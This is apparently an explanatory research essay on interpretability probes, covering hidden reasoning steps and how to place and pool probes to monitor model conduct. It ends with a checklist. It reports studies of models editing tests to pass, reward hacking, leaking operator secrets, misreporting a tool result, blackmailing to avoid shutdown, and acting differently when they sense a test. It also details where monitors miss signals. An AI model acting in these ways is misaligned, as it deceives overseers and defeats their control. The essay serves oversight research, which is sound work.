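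Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. A probe of the same design read B with 64% accuracy before the chain. B still counts as "not derived" under the 90% rule, but the rule also misses a value that is certainly there. At the last token of the prompt, the same probe read the first of the two digits in B's equation with only 59% accuracy, while testing with minimal pairs identified it perfectly.

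A sceptic could also cite the 64% against Kudo and colleagues, since always guessing the most common value would be right only about 20% of the time. In other simple tests, the state exceeds the copy ceiling by 12 to 38 percentage points, and on this task, replacing the sum's directions while leaving the copy in had the 30% effect described earlier. Together, these results would suggest that the model has at least partly worked out B before it writes.

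The stricter tests don't confirm it. In the operation swap, the states favoured the difference on both addition and subtraction problems, and only a small part of the signal changed with the operation. This result is unclear rather than evidence of absence, because the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote a correct sum.

Replacing states showed more clearly where the written B comes from. In the original format, the chain first repeats the equation "B = 2 + 3". In a small check outside the planned analysis, replacing the whole state at the end of the equation in the prompt, or at the prompt's last token, never changed the written B across 40 pairs, presumably because the model computes B from the repeated equation. In a shorter format, where the model writes only "B = 5, A = 6", replacing the state at the end of the equation changed the written B in 96% of pairs. But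 that token is the digit 3, and replacing only the directions for the copied digit also changed the written B in 96% of pairs. Replacing B's own directions, with the copy removed, changed it in 2%.

So the model appears to add the digits when it writes B. These tests can't show whether it had also formed a B earlier and left it unused.

### Answering without a chain

Whether the model uses what a probe reads is a clearer question when the model has to answer immediately, because then B never appears in the text. Qwen2.5 7B gets about 69% of such problems right. Probes read B with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the prompt and 74% just before the answer.

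Replacing B's directions was a weak test here, because removing the copied digits and the answer left only 35% to 54% of those directions. Merin therefore replaced whole states. Five tokens lie between the last digit of B's equation and the token just before the answer: the semicolon, the "A" and question mark of the question, and the "A" and equals sign of the line the model completes. If the model works out B and passes it along these tokens, replacing the states at all five after every layer should change the answer.

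The pairs were built so that a carried B would produce an answer that belongs to neither problem:

| | Equation for A | Equation for B | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | A = 2 + B | B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Partner problem | A = 1 + B | B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Original with the partner's B | A = 2 + B | – | 5 | 7 |

If B travels through the five tokens on its own, the answer should become 7. Merin tested two types of pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each, and the predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. When Merin instead replaced the state at the digit that differed between the two problems, the predicted answer appeared in 88% to 90% of cases. The model therefore doesn't carry a separate B past the equation.

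The model could still form B at the end of the equation and read it from there. To test this, Merin used pairs that differed only in the first digit of B's equation and the number added to B, so the equation's last digit was the same in both. Replacing the state at that last digit gave the predicted answer in about 6% of pairs, so the model has at most a weak representation of B there. The digits' own tokens continue to affect the answer until about layer 23 of 28, which suggests that the model puts the answer together late.

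Both problems in these pairs have the same answer, so the test can't detect a finished answer that travels through the five tokens. Merin ran it again with pairs that had different answers but the same number added to B. Replacing the five states then gave the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs. That is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold Merin had set in advance for a positive result, so whether a finished answer travels through these tokens remains unresolved.

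A later breakdown traced most of the 8% to the equals sign. Replacing the state there gave the partner's answer in more than 5% of pairs, while the other four tokens together gave 1% to 2%. The effect appeared only from about layer 20. The model may begin to form the answer one token early, or the equals sign may hold copies of the digits that later layers combine. If the line "A =" counts as part of the output, as it does in the original format, either explanation is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' view that models don't derive answers while reading the problem. But Merin looked for the location only after seeing the result, so the finding should be checked in a new test.

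As with the city and the capital, a probe can read a value from a state that doesn't affect the direct answer. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for B is correct 58% of the time, nearly three times as often as always guessing the most common value, but replacing the whole state there has no effect on the direct answer. The original conclusion about sub-answers holds up fairly well for this model, but the probe results alone couldn't have established it, because they don't show which positions the answer depends on.

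### A running total in a looped model

Merin also tested whether the extra loops in Ouro-1.4B serve as a hidden chain of thought. When the model answers school maths problems without written steps, its accuracy rises from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. But nearly all the gain comes with the second loop, which also improves results on tests with no arithmetic.

The closer look used problems of the form x + y − z. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The model never writes the intermediate value, which is 60 here. Merin read the model's state at the answer's tens digit, just before the model writes the units digit, and compared these problems with matched problems whose first step was a subtraction.

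| Share of remaining variation explained by | Addition first | Subtraction first |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| x − y | 0.004 | 0.008 |

From these rounded figures, D₊ is 0.002, D₋ is 0.007 and I is 0.0045. The needed value explains 0.007 on average, so the ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded figures), well above the threshold of 0.30. The state at this token therefore holds something that varies with the operation.

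The tens digit complicates this test because it depends on whether the units carry or borrow. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add and found that later digits of the result became partly readable before the models produced them when an earlier digit depended on a carry. Ouro's signal could have come from the same source. After Merin removed the variation that carries and borrows explain, the ratio was still 0.57, above a threshold of 0.25 recalculated for this set of problems. The result is narrow, though, because the lead of x + y over x − y on addition problems almost vanished.

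The pattern also has a second explanation that no probe can rule out. Since the answer is x + y − z, adding z back gives x + y, so a model that reached the answer another way and kept a copy of z could produce the same pattern. A real running total would most naturally appear at the end of the sentence that gives y, before the model has read z. The swap showed no clear sign of one there, although it would probably have detected a total as strong as the signal at the tens digit.

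The evidence that Ouro uses x + y is just as weak. Replacing the directions for x + y at the end of each of the first three loops changed the units digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Replacing the directions for the answer did so in 91%. The value x + y counted as unused under the rule set in advance, which compared it with x − y. Merin later judged that comparison too weak and left the question open. Ouro may compute x + y on the way to the answer, but these results don't establish that it does.

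### How faint a value the tests can detect

Many of these results are small percentages, so it matters whether the tests can detect a value that the model uses but stores only weakly. Merin checked this in the five small transformers by adding noise to the data used to estimate the replaced directions. The simplest form of the replacement still detected the used value in all five models when that value explained only 0.5% of the variation, slightly less than x + y explains in Ouro.

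Removing the copied inputs can make the test miss values the model uses. When the removal left 55% or more of the value's directions, the test still worked in all five models, even for faint values. When it left 26% to 44%, the test detected a strong value in only three of the five models and a faint one in none. In one model, the test classed a value as unused even though replacing it without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs. A report of a failed replacement should therefore give the share of directions that remained, along with a successful replacement at a similar distance from the output and with a similar signal strength. The country in Qwen2.5 7B kept 99% of its directions, so the success there is little evidence that the test works for fainter values.

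The noise affected only the measurement, and the small models still stored the value strongly. Nobody has yet run the same check on a model that uses a faintly stored value.

The evidence also covers few models and simple tasks. The digit-copying result comes from four models with at most 7 billion parameters. The tests of computed values in pretrained models mainly used Qwen2.5 7B and Ouro-1.4B on short sums, which had only single digits for Qwen. A model might answer "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" directly from a memorised table of digit combinations, which would also explain why the digits' own tokens matter until so late. Longer problems would make such a table impractical, and a model might then have to hold B somewhere. The re-test covered one of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues studied and one of their five levels of difficulty, so a different model might still form sub-answers before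 it writes.

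## Placing probes to monitor a model's conduct

In the Toronto example, we know what the missing step is and the first token where it can appear. An overseer monitoring a model's conduct rarely knows either. The overseer may want to know whether a coding agent is cheating on its task, or whether a model classifies its situation as a test. Cheating can take many forms, and the agent could decide to cheat at any token. So besides choosing which positions and layers to read, the overseer has to decide which examples to train a probe on and how to combine readings from many tokens.

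Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied a fairly simple case in which one agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. Each time the first agent is about to write, a linear probe reads the state at the last token of its input. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUC of 0.98, meaning it scored a leaking call above a non-leaking call from the same scenario and round 98% of the time. With a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, it caught 82% of the leaks.

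### What the labels teach a probe

Labels for conduct depend on a definition, whereas the label in a two-hop question is a fact, such as that Toronto is in Canada. A poor definition can ruin a probe even if it reads the right states. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in an environment where it could edit the tests. An agent that deletes a failing test has tried to cheat, even if another test still fails and the attempt earns nothing. Probes and other monitors trained to detect only successful cheating had AUCs of 0.133 to 0.650 for detecting attempts. Those scoring below 0.5 tended to rate cheating attempts as more honest than honest work. Training on all attempts, successful or not, raised the range to 0.962–0.998.

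Jiang and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, and Raghav compared only calls from the same scenario and round. Without such matching, a probe can score well by recognising situations in which bad conduct is common. For example, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, the domain of the prompt could be identified almost perfectly from a Llama model's hidden states, with an AUC of 0.999, while the best probe for what the model would later do reached 0.801. That probe's accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one domain and testing on another gave no improvement for five of the six pairs of domains.

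*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. In some runs, a model copied a memorised solution despite an instruction to solve the problem independently. Goodfire found a direction for its probes by taking the difference between average hidden states on simple synthetic code examples with and without cheating. The probes caught some cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they worked on data well beyond their training examples. However, a probe can also respond to a topic rather than to the model's conduct.

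To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. This is good evidence that the direction has a general meaning, something like gaming a measure, and isn't a quirk of the code examples. But that text only describes gaming, so a monitor using this direction might also flag an honest model that is summarising an article about cheating. The harmless examples should include such texts.

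Raghav's probe has a related weakness in that it also flags disclosures the operator permits. It mostly detects that the agent is about to disclose something, not whether the disclosure breaks a rule. Training a probe to tell the difference requires examples of the same act in both permitted and forbidden versions.

### Which positions to read

| Position | What a probe there can catch | What it can miss |
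|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | The model's reaction to the request | Anything that depends on later text |
| Start of the answer | A plan or judgement that shapes the whole answer | Changes of course while writing |
| Token before each action | The choice of that action, given all the reasoning so far | Plans for actions several steps ahead |
| Every generated token | Judgements that form at unpredictable points | Steps completed while reading the prompt |

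In a chat model, special tokens after the user's message open the assistant's turn, so the first two positions are only a few tokens apart, but they can hold different information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Descriptions that mentioned these biases appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

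If a model reasons before it acts, a probe that reads only the end of the prompt may be too early. Raghav also tested gpt-oss-20b, which writes private reasoning first. The probe at the last prompt token had an AUC of 0.82, while a probe that read every token of the reasoning and kept the highest score had an AUC of 0.91. The test contained only 26 leaks, and the last-token probe had reached 0.91 on earlier episodes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Reading the reasoning reduces warning time only slightly, because the overseer still gets the score before the agent discloses anything. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) similarly uses a monitor that reads the reasoning if there is any, and the answer if there isn't.

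Probing earlier in an episode doesn't give a much earlier warning. Raghav's probe was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current round or the next, and poor at predicting whether an episode would ever contain one. The agent may not have formed an intention to leak in the early rounds, since the other agent hadn't yet written the message that would persuade it. A probe can't read a decision that depends on text the model hasn't seen, just as it can't read "Canada" before the word "Toronto" appears.

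Some misconduct may involve no earlier judgement. In another of Fraser-Taliante and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model misreported the result, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers conclude that the model probably noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. A deception probe placed at the start of the answer would have detected nothing.

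### Combining readings from many tokens

A monitor that reads many tokens has to turn them into one decision. If s_i is the probe's score at token i of n, the simplest options are the last score, the mean and the maximum. Another is attention pooling, which learns a vector q that decides how much each token counts and a vector v that scores it:

mean = (1/n) Σ_i s_i

maximum = max_i s_i

attention = Σ_i α_i (v · h_i), with α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

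The maximum is sensitive to a signal at a single token, but it also gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. Suppose the probe's threshold produces a false alarm at 0.1% of harmless tokens. If the readings are independent, the share of harmless 2,000-token texts with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

To flag only 1% of harmless texts, the rate per token would have to be

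1 − 0.99^(1/2000) ≈ 0.000005,

or about five in a million.

Neighbouring tokens often have similar states, so their probe readings aren't independent. If false alarms came in runs of 20 tokens, a rate of 0.1% per token would produce one run per ten texts on average, and the monitor would flag about 10% of harmless texts. The overseer can set the threshold without knowing how strongly the readings depend on one another, by running the complete monitor on, say, 10,000 harmless texts of the usual length and choosing the threshold that 100 of them exceed.

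The mean has the opposite weakness. Suppose that scores on harmless tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that bad conduct raises the score by d at k of the n tokens. The mean then rises by kd/n. Since the mean itself has a standard deviation of 1/√n, the signal is worth

kd/√n

standard deviations. A very strong signal of 8 at one token in 2,000 raises the mean by only 0.18 of its standard deviations, which is almost impossible to detect.

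The next table gives the share of bad texts that each method would catch under these assumptions if it flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. The rolling method averages every window of 10 adjacent tokens and takes the highest average.

| Signal in a 2,000-token text | Mean | Maximum | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at one token | 2% | Over 99% | Usually missed |
| 2 at ten adjacent tokens | 3% | 8% | Over 97% |
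| 0.2 at every token | Over 99% | 2% | Usually missed |

So the best method depends on how the signal spreads over the text, which is just what an overseer usually doesn't know.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both weaknesses at Google DeepMind. Their probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. This is different from monitoring the model's own conduct, but the pooling problem is the same. The researchers trained most of the probes on short texts, then tested them on texts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request might appear alongside several repositories of ordinary code.

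| Pooling | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 learned maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a 10-token window, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short texts, the mean missed only 14% of attacks, and the sum of maxima falsely flagged about 1% of ordinary requests. A threshold that works at one length can therefore fail badly at another. With a simple maximum over 900,000 independent tokens, a false-alarm rate of two per million tokens would flag more than 80% of harmless texts. Training on long texts also solved the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. These findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

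On shorter texts, too, the best method depends on where the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared pooling methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For detecting high-stakes conversations, averaging over the tokens gave an AUC of 0.774 on unfamiliar data, against 0.687 for the last token, because the stakes depend on the whole situation. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the last token was best at 0.879 and averaging was worst. However, the replies in that dataset followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so this result may reflect the template more than sycophancy.

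To detect reward hacking, Jiang and colleagues averaged the eight highest token scores in a turn of up to 600 tokens. They used cross-validation on the training problems to choose this method over the mean, the last token, attention and a rolling window. Averaging a few high scores is a reasonable compromise when the evidence might be one edited line or several.

Attention pooling could in principle learn which tokens to weight, but only with enough examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that it did worse than a plain mean when harmful examples were rare or answers were long. It also matters that a probe is trained on the kind of states it will read in use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. This was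 worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUC. The paper didn't test directions fitted on every token, which might have done better.

False alarms also accumulate over an agent's actions. Raghav's test episodes had about 20 scored calls each. If 5% of harmless calls trigger an alarm independently, 64% of harmless 20-call episodes will contain at least one alarm, and Raghav finds that halting on any alarm would stop most harmless episodes. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many deceptive runs when false alarms are kept rare. The probe for falsified claims in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUC of 0.979, but caught only 57% of deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, and 19% at 1%. It read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts of Gemini's runs. The method can therefore be used on closed models, but it can't reveal anything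 that Gemini left out of the transcript.

### Which layers to read

There is no standard depth for a probe of conduct. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that more complex judgements form in later layers. But *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the source of their high-stakes training data, used layer 31 of 80 in a larger Llama model. That is 39% of the way through the model, compared with 63% in the smaller one, so a depth that works well in one model may not work well in another. The two studies also used different measures to choose the layer.

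Middle layers are a sensible place to start. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on middle layers detected types of tool-use error that they had not been trained on. Jiang and colleagues' token-level probe uses layers 18 and 24 of 36 together, so it doesn't depend on a single layer.

Testing probes on data similar to their training data may not show which layers are better. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 in Bajwa and Poesio's study had an AUC of at least 0.996 in cross-validation. Yet none of their probes at layer 12 scored above 0.706 on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie, though the best reached 0.992 on a set that was closer to the training data. Researchers should therefore choose a layer by testing probes on kinds of scenario they haven't seen. They should estimate the finished probe's accuracy the same way, because ordinary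 cross-validation can put near-copies of a scenario in both the training and test sets. *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* warns that this may make a probe look more reliable than it is.

### Answers that form before the model writes them

A written chain of thought has thousands of positions where a probe could be placed, and the model may reach a conclusion long before writing it down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such conclusions in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained attention-pooling probes on partial chains of thought to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They compared the probes with two other methods: cutting off the reasoning and making the model answer at once, and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer.

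On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the probes predicted the answer well from the start of the reasoning, while Gemini could identify it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text monitor changed as the reasoning continued. A value near zero means they rose together.

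| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call the easy cases performative, because the model goes on writing as if it were undecided. That may be too strong for some of them. A model can start with a good guess and use the written steps to check it, and on easy questions the check will usually confirm the guess. The probe would predict the answer equally well whether the model was checking a guess or had already settled on the answer. The model could also produce the answer when cut off, so it can use the information that the probe detects early.

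Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at every layer, while probes that used attention to pool across tokens worked in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three-quarters of GPT-OSS's. The single-token probes probably did poorly because only some tokens in a long chain of thought hold the current answer, and their positions vary from one chain to another.

When a task requires many dependent steps, the answer appears much later. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small nonlinear probe to read individual states. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted, and passed 90% only after the last digit. We would expect this from the limit on serial depth. The probe worked best about three-quarters of the way up the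 layers in both models they studied.

A probe at the start of the reasoning can catch a conclusion the model reaches by recall or habit, but not one that depends on a long calculation. If a model has to work out whether it could do something without being caught, a probe may be able to detect the answer only near the end of the reasoning.

### Whether the model takes its situation for a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises a safety test, and it may not mention the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and used the autoencoder to describe the hidden state at each one. They flagged a transcript if another model judged that at least one description referred to an evaluation.

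This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The researchers also flagged two of 50 control transcripts, which came from ordinary work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so here too the method detected a topic rather than a belief about the situation. With only 50 controls, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so results just above 5% are hard to interpret.

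Nobody can check directly whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within the noise. Pushing the hidden states towards or away from a direction for evaluation awareness raised or lowered the measure accordingly on six evaluations. These results support using the method to compare conditions, but flagging 20% of a model's transcripts doesn't mean it believes it is being tested 20% of the time, because the rule of flagging a transcript on any of 50 tokens is arbitrary.

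The method did worst on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the autoencoder detected this awareness. Sampling may be part of the reason. If a judgement is readable at 20 of 3,000 tokens, a sample of 50 will include at least one of those 20 only about 28% of the time. But the descriptions also showed no sign of this awareness at tokens right next to the model's statement that it might be in a test. Sampling more tokens wouldn't fix that by itself. The judgement may be readable only at another layer.

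*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens to gather evidence on whether such a judgement affects conduct. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens during safety tests, and removing the directions for these words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. This is stronger evidence than a lens reading alone. However, the removal could also have changed behaviour by making the model less likely to write these words, which would change what it wrote next.

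A model can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use even when its written reasoning contains no detectable mention of a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (Python annotations) more often when the task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of an evaluation. The models still added type hints more often when the task looked like an evaluation, by 7 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65 in a smaller Qwen model. The models may have judged that they were being tested without writing it down. Or they may have learned to add type hints directly in response to certain features of the prompt, in which case a probe for "this is a test" could find nothing even though the model's conduct still changed.

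### Comparing probes with the text

A probe is worth having only if it improves on a monitor that reads the transcript. In Raghav's test, a language model with no special training had an AUC of 0.75, far below the probe's 0.98. But a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe reached 0.96, so most of the probe's advantage over the language model came from the labels, not from access to hidden states.

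A small pre-registered test of the Jacobian lens had a similar result. It used a model based on Qwen2.5 7B that was known to follow hints in the prompt without saying so. The lens detected this behaviour with an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for word frequencies, and the difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. On control prompts with the hints removed, labelled the same as their hinted versions, the lens scored 0.591, with a confidence interval of 0.532 to 0.659, entirely above chance.

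Probes add the least when the output itself reveals the misconduct, as *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues for cheats that a program can check. They should help most when the text shows no sign of it, but those cases are the hardest to label, so evidence about them is scarce. The secrets in Raghav's study, for instance, were exact strings that a simple filter could have caught, and the study didn't test encoded leaks.

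Some monitoring methods require neither reading the transcript nor probing hidden states. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects unspoken reward hacking by cutting the reasoning short and checking how much reward the model can already obtain. A model that has found a shortcut needs little reasoning to get a high score.

Combining monitors often works better than choosing one. Kramár and colleagues used their probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. But adding a second check doesn't always fix false alarms. Raghav found that a monitor still stopped most harmless episodes after a text-based check was added.

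### What carries over from two-hop questions

The same limits on which positions and layers can hold a reasoning step apply whether the model is reasoning about its conduct or about geography. Here too, the model may not use a judgement that a probe can read.

Jiang and colleagues' labels are less certain than geographical facts because they came mostly from GPT-5.4's judgement of the finished code and tests. A human audit of 305 cases matched 97% of the labels, but the 0.997 AUC of their best monitor still measures agreement with those labels.

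A disposition is also harder to locate than a bridge entity. Replacing Canada with Japan at one token has a predictable effect on the answer, while a tendency to flatter users may affect every token a little and have no natural substitute. Judgements that depend on known factors are a partial exception. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used a psychological theory of blame, in which a verdict depends on factors such as intention, foreknowledge and control. Linear probes could read some of these factors at the token where the model was about to give its verdict, even in types of scenario that were absent from training. Shifting the hidden state along the factors' directions changed the verdicts broadly as the theory predicts. Researchers can use the theory to decide which intermediate steps to probe for, but they have no equally well-tested list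 for cheating or deception.

### A checklist

1. Define the conduct by what the model does, and count failed attempts. Write down which similar acts are permitted.
2. Collect bad and harmless examples of the same tasks. Include permitted versions of the act and harmless texts that discuss it.
3. Decide when a warning has to arrive. To stop a reply, read the end of the prompt and the tokens that open the answer. To stop an action, also read the reasoning and the token just before the action. If the judgement could form anywhere, read every generated token.
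4. Rule out positions that come before the text on which the judgement depends.
5. Train probes at several depths, for example every fourth layer from a quarter of the way up, and choose among them on kinds of scenario left out of training.
6. Compare the last token, the mean, the average of the few highest scores and a rolling window. Fit each probe on the positions it will read in use. Try attention pooling only with plenty of examples.
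7. Set the threshold by running the whole monitor on harmless texts, or complete agent runs, of the length expected in use. Repeat this if the length changes.
8. Test the finished monitor once, on scenarios that played no part in steps 5 to 7.
9. Train a text classifier on the same labels. If it does as well, the hidden states add nothing for this target.
10. Before claiming that the model acts because of what the probe reads, change that value and check that the conduct changes.
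11. Decide what follows an alarm, such as a second monitor, a human review or a halt, and work out how many harmless runs it would interrupt.
12. Report the positions, layers and pooling method, with the share of bad cases caught at the chosen false-alarm rate per text or per run.
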